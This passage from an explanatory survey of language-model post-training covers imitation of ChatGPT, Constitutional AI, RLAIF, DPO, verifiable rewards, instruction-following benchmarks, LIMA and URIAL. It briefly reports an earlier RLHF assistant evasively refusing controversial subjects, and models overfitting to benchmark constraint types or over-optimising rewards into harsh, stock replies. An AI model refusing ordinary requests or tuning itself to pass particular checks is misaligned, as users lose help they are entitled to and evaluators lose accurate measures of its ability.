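The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained student and 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. Training raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, but nearly everything it said was wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

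The students also copied ChatGPT's caution as part of its style. They learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did, and so produced less toxic text than their base models. Human decisions about ChatGPT's safety training therefore affected the students through its outputs.

Gudibande and colleagues also tried imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task. They had it write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions people might look up on Wikipedia.

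| Finetuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the benchmark | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so targeted imitation closed more than half the gap for the larger student. The researchers took this as a sign that copying a specific ability is much easier than copying all of them. But the benchmark requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so training on chatty conversations could lower the score without any loss of knowledge. Training on very short answers could also raise it without teaching the model much. The researchers mention a conflict between conversational data and benchmarks as a likely cause of the declines.

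Despite their criticism, they report that imitation taught the students to follow instructions far better than their base models did, and they recommend it to developers who already have a strong base model and want to avoid expensive annotation. But 150 million tokens of conversation could not supply the knowledge ChatGPT had gained in pretraining. They also warned that training a student to state facts it doesn't know could teach it to guess.

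### Larger and better synthetic datasets

Gudibande and colleagues left open whether much larger and more varied imitation data would close the gap. Li and colleagues soon found some evidence that quality mattered. As they added training data, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose more than twice as fast with GPT-4's responses as with Alpaca's original ones. But style can raise a win rate, so this result alone doesn't refute the criticism.

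Later developers used far more data and aimed it at particular skills. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a finetuning set of about 5.27 million examples, roughly a hundred times the size of Alpaca's. Two stronger models, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the mathematics and code, and 85% of those examples included reasoning. For some problems, the student model generated ten answers and a teacher model corrected the wrong ones, so that the student could learn from its own mistakes as well as from polished solutions.

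A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter student improved most on physics problems after training on the reasoning of a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Two teachers with more than 100 billion parameters helped less, perhaps because the student could not reliably reproduce their reasoning or because their solutions differed too much in length from its own.

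The strongest reply comes from pretraining on synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026) compares a 600-million-parameter model pretrained entirely on such data with two otherwise identical models pretrained on Wikipedia or educational documents. The synthetic-data model scored 11 to 17 points higher than the other two, even after they had been instruction-tuned. This gain goes well beyond style, but it also fits the original criticism, which predicted that broad imitation would need data on a scale closer to pretraining. More data also doesn't remove the dependence on the teacher. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the teacher's ability limits what its data can offer, and that the student may pick up the teacher's biases and false claims.

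### Olmo 3 and open training data

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how routine this practice has become. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as separate stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the first two stages in its experiments and lists their training data. The SFT stage has 2.1 million examples, including about 302,000 from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Another 228,000 cover tool use, 186,000 Python programming and 137,000 instructions with precise constraints.

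Models may need separate training data to learn to follow precise constraints. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers got a post-trained model to generate about 930,000 examples resembling its training data, and finetuned the earlier OLMo 2 7B on them. The finetuned model came close to the one trained with the original recipe on every benchmark except the one for instruction following.

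Developers now also look for unwanted traits in a teacher's outputs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that synthetic instructions mentioning a knowledge cutoff were associated with made-up cutoff dates and answers that opened with "As an AI language model", so the OLMo 2 team removed those instructions from some of its data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) filtered "identity leaks" out of the responses of its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. Legal terms can carry over too. *EngGPT2* (2026) used an NVIDIA dataset written with Qwen and DeepSeek models, and anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset must comply with the licences of both.

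Publishing the data makes part of this lineage visible. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the release of the Swiss model's finetuning and preference data, along with a checkpoint from each post-training stage. But a public dataset doesn't reveal how the model that wrote it was trained. For example, anyone can read the WildChat conversations, while the human judgements that shaped ChatGPT's replies remain private.

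## From December 2022: preferences and rewards without human judges

Language models can both write responses and judge them. In December 2022, the month Self-Instruct appeared, researchers at Anthropic replaced some of the human rankings in the InstructGPT recipe with a model's judgements. This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert describes it as an alternative that appeared soon after RLHF took off and made experiments faster. Other researchers then found ways to remove the reinforcement learning, the separate reward model or the judge. A developer can make any one of these changes without the others.

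### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful responses. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies from the team's earlier RLHF assistant, so it often refused to discuss controversial subjects. The team replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English.

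The first stage produced examples for SFT. The researchers started with a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not harmless. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then told the model to point out anything harmful in its reply, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they told it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against hacking. The training example contains only the original request and the rewritten reply.

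The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then finetuned a base model on all the revisions and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them.

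The second stage produced preference data. The finetuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate judge, normally a base model, received the conversation, one principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. One such principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the judge assigned to "A" and "B" became the training targets for the reward model.

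These soft targets limit how far apart the reward model places two responses. If the judge prefers A with probability $q$, and $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's, the loss for the pair is

$$-\big[\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big].$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, so the ideal gap is $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A judgement of 60% gives an ideal gap of 0.41, and one of 99% gives 4.6. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no ideal gap. This mattered when the researchers had the judge reason in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, and the models trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by forcing every target into the range from 40% to 60%.

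Bai and colleagues used AI judgements only for harmlessness and kept human judgements for helpfulness. They trained the reward model on 182,831 comparisons by the AI judge and 135,296 by people, so more than 40% of its data came from humans. The helpful model that wrote the revisions had also been trained with RLHF. The 2022 experiment therefore shows that AI feedback can replace human labels for harmlessness in a system that still depends on human judgements elsewhere.

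Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the test favoured it, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human harmlessness labels used to train the rival model came from an earlier period, when workers had picked the more harmless response without that instruction. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of replacing human judges from the effect of changing the judging criteria. Too much training against the new reward also had side effects, such as harsh replies and stock phrases like "you are valued".

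### Comparing human and AI judges

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judges with an AI and kept the rest of the method the same. They took existing datasets in which people had compared pairs of responses, and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, compare the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

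The order of the two responses affected the AI judge's choice, so the researchers asked it twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. Human evaluators then ranked the finished models' responses.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

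No difference between AI and human feedback in this table is statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each response separately and judged 88% harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT.

The AI judge agreed with people's choices on 78% of the summaries. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73–77% agreement among human annotators, but they measured the judge only on pairs where the annotator was confident, which were probably easier. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with people only 69% of the time, even with the best prompt. The models still performed about equally well, perhaps because a reward model learns from many labels and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

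Both kinds of feedback made responses longer, which can sway evaluators, but both still beat SFT after the researchers corrected for length. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction. Combining human and AI labels worked no better than human labels alone. The main practical advantage of AI labelling was cost, as the researchers estimated that it was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling.

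The PaLM 2 judges had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning, so AI feedback can work without an RLHF model as the judge. The judges' training could still have used human ratings without reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's FeedME did.

The judge also didn't have to be larger than the model it trained. The judge's agreement with people on summaries fell from 78% with the largest PaLM 2 to 62.7% with the smallest, which was the same size as the model being trained. But evaluators preferred the model trained on the smallest judge's labels to the SFT model 68% of the time.

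Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge gave each response a score from 1 to 10, and they averaged the possible scores by their probabilities:

$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x, y).$$

If the judge assigns 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5, which the researchers then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, this direct method beat SFT 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. In the dialogue test, the judge and the starting model had the same weights. The model improved without a stronger model to learn from, which suggests that it could recognise better responses than it usually wrote.

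### Direct preference optimisation

PPO requires several networks and repeated sampling from the model in training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO) that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, derived above for InstructGPT. Rearranged for a prompt $x$, that formula gives the reward in terms of the best model, $\pi^*$:

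$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

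$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. At the start of training, $\pi_\phi$ equals $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the judge's choice would justify a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference. Training then has to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. If the preferred response has 200 tokens, raising the probability of each by about 5% is enough.

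Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The update is larger when the model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the model could degenerate without this weighting. They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and it matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

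DPO replaces the optimiser but doesn't specify who or what judges the responses. Rafailov and colleagues present it as a way to learn from people's choices, but the loss uses only the two responses and a record of which one was preferred. A person, a language model or a program could have made that choice, so we can't tell from a developer's use of DPO whether any person judged the model's outputs. Some researchers call DPO on a model's judgements RLAIF, although it involves no reinforcement learning.

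### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

*UltraFeedback* (2023) supplied the AI judgements for one of the best-known DPO models. Each of its 64,000 prompts went to four language models, and GPT-4 rated the responses on qualities such as instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on these ratings predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time on average across four preference benchmarks, better than earlier open reward models.

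Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used the dataset to train a chat model with no new human annotation. They finetuned Mistral 7B, a base model, on conversations that GPT-3.5 had written. Their first attempt produced a model that opened answers to questions like "How do I clean my car?" by explaining that it had no personal experiences. They filtered out such responses and cut the set of conversations from 1.47 million to about 200,000.

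For the DPO stage, they used the response GPT-4 rated highest on average as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. Always rejecting the worst response would have made the two responses in each pair too easy to tell apart. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. When the researchers skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to the base model, it learned nothing useful, which fits the earlier argument for doing SFT before RLHF.

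Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF. On AlpacaEval, Llama 2-Chat was slightly ahead, by 92.7% to 90.6%. GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks and had also rated Zephyr's training data, which gave Zephyr an advantage over Llama 2-Chat. Zephyr was much weaker at mathematics and code than the proprietary models, and Tunstall and colleagues did not consider its safety.

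Zephyr follows instructions without RLHF in its own training. But human judgements still influenced it indirectly, because GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT conversations and GPT-4 rated the responses, and Tunstall and colleagues list both as RLHF models.

### How much a stronger teacher explains

Tunstall and colleagues concluded that preference learning was critical to Zephyr's results. However, WizardLM 70B, a larger model trained only by imitation, scored 7.71 on MT-Bench, higher than Zephyr. Zephyr's teacher also changed between stages. GPT-3.5 wrote the examples for the first stage, and the stronger GPT-4 judged the responses for the second. Some of the second stage's gain could therefore have come from using a better teacher rather than from preference learning.

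Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this explanation on several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They used the same set of prompts throughout and compared four kinds of training:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as the judge.
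- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as the judge.

They reserved most prompts for DPO because SFT improved little after the first 10%. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval with the same judge and judging prompt as in training, which should have helped the models trained on preferences.

Adding GPT-4's feedback to SFT on GPT-3.5's answers usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 had also written the SFT answers, its feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. The researchers concluded that the reported gains from AI feedback were almost entirely due to using a weaker model to write the SFT answers.

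They illustrated one possible reason with a toy problem in which a student chooses among 100 responses. The teacher's responses typically rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. If the student learns from comparisons of its own responses, it improves, but it has few excellent responses to reinforce. If it imitates the teacher, it gets close to the 80th percentile directly. But this can't fully explain the main experiments, because every preference pair in them included one of the teacher's answers.

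Another experiment suggests that the base model also limits what a model can learn from preference data. The researchers trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on preference pairs built from their own responses and from each other's. Mistral won 68.5% of comparisons after training on Llama's pairs and 71.1% after training on its own. Llama won 47.6% with Mistral's pairs and 45.0% with its own. Changing the data affected the win rate much less than changing the base model.

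This criticism also applies to part of Lee and colleagues' work. Their main AI judge was much larger than the model in training, and their SFT baseline was not trained on that judge's answers. But imitation of a stronger model can't explain the helpful dialogue result in which the judge and the starting model were identical. AI feedback can therefore add something beyond distillation, although for a small model with access to GPT-4's answers, imitation may be a simpler way to get the same benefit.

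Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their finding to human feedback, where the gains of RLHF over SFT are well documented. They explain the difference by the different strengths of people and language models. Writing a detailed, well-informed answer takes a person time and knowledge, and a paid labeler may have little incentive to do it, but the same person can easily recognise and prefer such an answer when a model writes it. The short shopping list that an InstructGPT labeler wrote fits this account. GPT-4 can write a long answer as easily as it can judge one, and judging may even take more computation because the model has to read two responses first. They did not test this explanation, but their finding still comes from a setting where the judge can also write excellent answers, unlike most human annotation.

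### Rewards from programs

Some instructions don't need a judge at all. Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue and adds "answer in under 50 words without commas". A program can split the response $y$ at the spaces, count the pieces and search for commas:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ has fewer than 50 words and no commas,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The response "Air scatters blue light from the Sun more than red light" has 11 words and no comma, so its reward is 1. Putting "Sure, here you go" at the front adds a comma and reduces the reward to 0. The one-word response "Bananas" also gets a reward of 1. The program checks only the constraints, so developers need another signal to ensure the response answers the question.

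*Tulu 3* (2024) notes that earlier open models such as Zephyr did well in chat evaluations but lagged in mathematics and on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions. The Tülu 3 team at the Allen Institute for AI responded partly with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a program that checks the model's output instead of from a reward model. RLVR came after SFT and preference tuning, so it refined a model that could already follow instructions.

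RLVR often uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative one become less probable. Suppose the model writes 16 responses and four pass the check. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing response has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every response equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A verifiable reward can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

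A model can also learn to pass particular checks without learning to obey constraints in general. IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as word counts and required keywords, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). Developers could train on those types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench to test for this, using constraints that models were unlikely to have been trained on. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports that IFBench has 58 types, each with its own checking program. Most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and had trouble with new ones.

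IFBench's developers acknowledge that the benchmark covers only constraints a program can check. A program can't check many of the things users ask for, and the constraints it can check can seem contrived, such as answering without commas, which few people need.

Scores on these benchmarks also depend on how researchers count. One measure is the share of constraints that the model meets, and another is the share of prompts for which it meets every constraint. If each prompt sets a word limit and bans commas, a model that stays under the limit 90% of the time and avoids commas 80% of the time meets 85% of the constraints. But if the failures are independent, it meets both constraints on only 72% of the prompts. The same problem arises in training, where a model rarely earns an all-or-nothing reward when a prompt has many constraints.

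### Checklists and constraints without a program

A checklist or rubric reward breaks a request into separate criteria and scores each one. For example, a user might ask for a polite letter to a landlord about broken heating, in no more than 150 words. A program can check the length, and a language model can judge the other criteria, such as whether the letter asks for a repair and whether it is polite. The reward can then be the share of criteria that the letter meets. Lambert describes rubric rewards as a more recent use of the model judges that developers first built for cheap preference data and evaluation. Rubric rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single checkable answer.

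Checklists were used earlier in evaluation. InfoBench, a benchmark listed in *Replay Failures as Successes*, splits 500 instructions into 2,250 such questions. A checklist shows which criterion a response failed, whereas an ordinary reward model's score doesn't. But a person or a model still has to write the list, and when a model judges politeness, its own training affects the reward.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, tried to avoid the outside judge. They used programs to check 23 types of "hard" constraint, such as a required format. For 25 types of "soft" constraint, such as style or role, they trained a small reward model on labels that come from the instructions themselves. Suppose one instruction is to describe a thunderstorm, and a second adds that it should sound like sports commentary. The model answers both. The method labels the second answer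 as meeting the style constraint and the first as not meeting it, without anyone reading either answer.

These labels are guesses, and their value depends on how well the model already follows instructions. Let $p$ be the probability that a response meets the constraint when the instruction includes it, and $q$ the probability when it doesn't. With equal numbers of both kinds of response, the share of constraint-meeting responses that carry a positive label is

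$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

If $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, this is 80%, so the reward model has a useful signal. If the model ignores the constraint, $p$ equals $q$ and the labels are no better than a coin toss. In practice the labels closely matched human annotators' judgements.

The final reward is the average over all the constraints in a prompt, using the program's result for hard constraints and the reward model's estimate for soft ones. To avoid too many low rewards at the start, Ren and colleagues built each instruction up from one constraint to five and trained on every version. Removing this gradual increase cut one model's IFEval score by 4.0 points, and replacing the programs with the reward model cut it by 4.2.

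| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | WritingBench before | WritingBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 43.6 | 65.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 78.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 | 83.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 | 87.1 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

IFEval scores rose for all four models. Scores on WritingBench, which tests writing tasks unlike those in the training data, hardly changed, and the strongest model's score fell. Gains on other unfamiliar tests were mostly between those on IFEval and WritingBench. The method seems to improve how well models follow constraints more than how well they write.

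"Label-free" describes only the reward. GPT-4o added the constraints to the 3,000 original instructions, and all the starting models were instruction-tuned or distilled from a stronger reasoning model. The experiment shows that a model which already follows instructions fairly well can improve without new human or AI judgements of its responses, but not that a base model could learn to follow instructions this way.

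### Obeying constraints and pleasing judges

A judge may prefer a lively 70-word answer to a dull one of 45 words, even if the prompt set a limit of 50. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), which tests programs that detect such violations, found the existing benchmark LLMBar unreliable for this purpose because "preference does not indicate instruction following". LLMBar pairs each instruction with a preferred and a rejected output. The paper instead introduces a benchmark of 820 examples in which each output is marked as satisfying its instruction or not.

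In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in training. In one stage, they trained NVIDIA's model by reinforcement learning on checkable instructions, such as keeping a response under 200 words. The reward came only from the checks, with no reward model and no KL penalty. They report that this kind of training can lower scores for human preference on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. Long training on the checks also made responses longer than the constraints required.

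The researchers therefore trained on instruction checks first and on preferences later, so that the preference stage, which they call RLHF, could repair the damage. In that stage, a large Qwen model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each pair of responses before scoring them. They say the preference stage had a negligible effect on instruction following in their final recipe. But when they trained on preferences both with and without written reasoning before the answer, instruction following dropped so much that they could not fully recover it. Yang and colleagues give no scores from before and after the instruction stage alone, so the size of the damage from that stage is unknown.

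A language model judges ArenaHard responses in place of human readers, so the result is strictly about a conflict between a program's checks and a model's preferences. It still shows that the two rewards push a model in different directions. One model can nevertheless do well on both, since the finished model scored 82.9 on IFBench and 83.5 on ArenaHard, each well above the score of the other NVIDIA model built from the same base.

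## From 2023: why so little finetuning is enough

Since reinforcement learning mainly strengthens responses that a model already gives, the ability to follow instructions has to come from an earlier stage. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested that this stage was pretraining. It described InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI argued that because this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, it could teach the model only a limited amount that was new.

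That argument is suggestive but weak, because a small amount of training can still teach a model something new. A better test is to shrink the finetuning, or remove parts of it, and see when the model stops following instructions. Starting in 2023, researchers cut the finetuning to a thousand examples, replaced it with a prompt, trained on answers without questions, and finally replaced it with three handwritten rules.

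### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) gave OpenAI's idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which of the formats it knows to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

The researchers finetuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit, and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They kept the prompts varied and the responses uniform in style, for example by removing Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

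Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. The comparison with text-davinci-003 is weak evidence about RLHF, because the two models had different base models. A fairer comparison was with a version of Alpaca that the researchers made by finetuning the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples, and it also did worse than LIMA.

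When the researchers finetuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples of the same kind, the scores ChatGPT gave its responses stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the scores by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA was weak at conversation, since all 1,000 examples had a single turn. In six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations and finetuned LLaMA again, failed turns fell from 15 out of 42 to one out of 46. They argue that 30 examples could hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must have learned most of that skill in pretraining.

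LIMA was finetuned only on human-written answers, with no reward model. But Zhou and colleagues found that loss on held-out text was a poor guide to quality, so they chose the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts. Judgements of model outputs therefore helped to select the model, as with InstructGPT's SFT baseline, though they were not used to train it.

### A prompt in place of finetuning

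Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of post-training token by token. Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. For each token in these answers, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

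The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Most of the tokens that differed concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of a response. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the two models' predictions matched for the breed's name, weight and length. The researchers found a similar pattern in two pairs of models where the tuned one had only had SFT.

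These figures make the models look more alike than they are in use. The base model always continued text that the chat model had written, so a wrong choice at one position didn't affect the next. If the two models disagreed at random on 22.3% of tokens, a base model writing on its own would depart from the chat model's answer after four or five tokens on average, and such an early departure can turn an answer into a list of further questions.

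*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests the idea by intervening in the output. Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", were supplied to steer it. These tokens made the model's probabilities about as concentrated as those of a post-trained model. This supports the claim that the base model can already continue text in a narrow, assistant-like way and needs a push to start. The result doesn't show whether the answers were right.

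Lin and colleagues turned their finding into a method called URIAL, which changes none of the model's weights. They put 1,011 tokens of text before every request, consisting of a general description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples. On their own test, where OpenAI models scored responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL. The chat version scored 4.47. With two stronger base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, URIAL scored higher than the developers' own tuned versions.

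URIAL involves no training, so no one judged a model's outputs to train it, but its prompt still depends indirectly on RLHF models. Lin and colleagues wrote the example answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary, after noticing that people preferred it. They adapted the prompt's description of the assistant from the one supplied with Llama-2-chat.

### Whether examples in the prompt suffice

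URIAL looked less impressive on MT-Bench, a standard benchmark that scores two-turn conversations out of 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare URIAL with the official tuned models.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
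| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Among the base models tested, URIAL won on the first turn only with those in the first two rows, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original paper. For the newer models, the tuned versions were well ahead, especially on the second turn.

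Part of the second-turn gap comes from the prompt, which shows only single-turn exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its tuned version. Adding more high-quality examples also helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

The official models had far more training data than fits in a prompt, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and finetuning on the same examples, from three up to 4,000. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost the same on the first turn, but finetuning scored clearly higher on the second. A prompt can therefore produce much of the same behaviour as finetuning on a small dataset, but it does not match the official models, which were finetuned on much more data.

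### Answers without questions

LIMA and URIAL both show the model which response goes with which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues removed that information in a method they call response tuning. They finetuned base models on LIMA's responses with the usual SFT loss, but replaced every instruction with an empty string.

A model trained this way sees good answers but never the questions they answer. If finetuning had to teach a model to match answers to questions, this model should produce fluent answers that don't fit the questions it is asked.

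The response-tuned model mostly answered the questions it was asked. On AlpacaEval, it won 43.3% of comparisons against a Llama-2-7B finetuned on the full LIMA pairs, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. Pairing the responses with instructions helped, but it accounts for a small part of the improvement.

Nearly a tenth of LIMA's responses begin by rephrasing the instruction, which gives the model information about the question. To check whether this affected the result, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite those responses without the rephrasing and repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, their other base model. The win rate was 43.3%, compared with 43.7% on the original data.

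The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat format could also have suggested a conversation, so the researchers replaced them with the letters A and B. Llama-2-7B's win rate fell only to 41.8%. The names of the markers therefore matter little, though the model still had a consistent marker showing where an answer should begin.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in prompts. Giving Mistral-7B-v0.2 URIAL's three answers without their questions produced a first-turn score of 6.94, almost the same as the 6.99 for complete pairs. The questions alone gave 5.90, lower than the 6.52 for no examples at all. Pairing each question with the answer to another one reduced the score to 5.04, so wrong pairings did much more harm than leaving the questions out.

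### How raising every answer can select the right one

It may seem odd that a model could learn to answer particular questions from data with no questions in it. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks a base model for a tiramisu recipe, and consider three possible continuations:

| Continuation | Base probability | Multiplied by | New weight | New probability |
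|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| The tiramisu recipe | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.92 |
| An answer to some other request | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |

The base model nearly always continues with another question. Finetuning then multiplies the probability of every continuation that looks like an answer by 10,000, whatever its topic. The resulting weights add up to 10.91, and dividing each by that total turns them back into probabilities. The recipe's probability is now about 0.92.

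The base model already assigned the recipe 1,000 times the probability of the unrelated answer, and multiplying both probabilities by the same number preserved that ratio. This change therefore added no connection between tiramisu and its recipe. The other question fell from first place because it didn't look like an answer.

In general, if $w(y)$ is the factor for response $y$, the new model is

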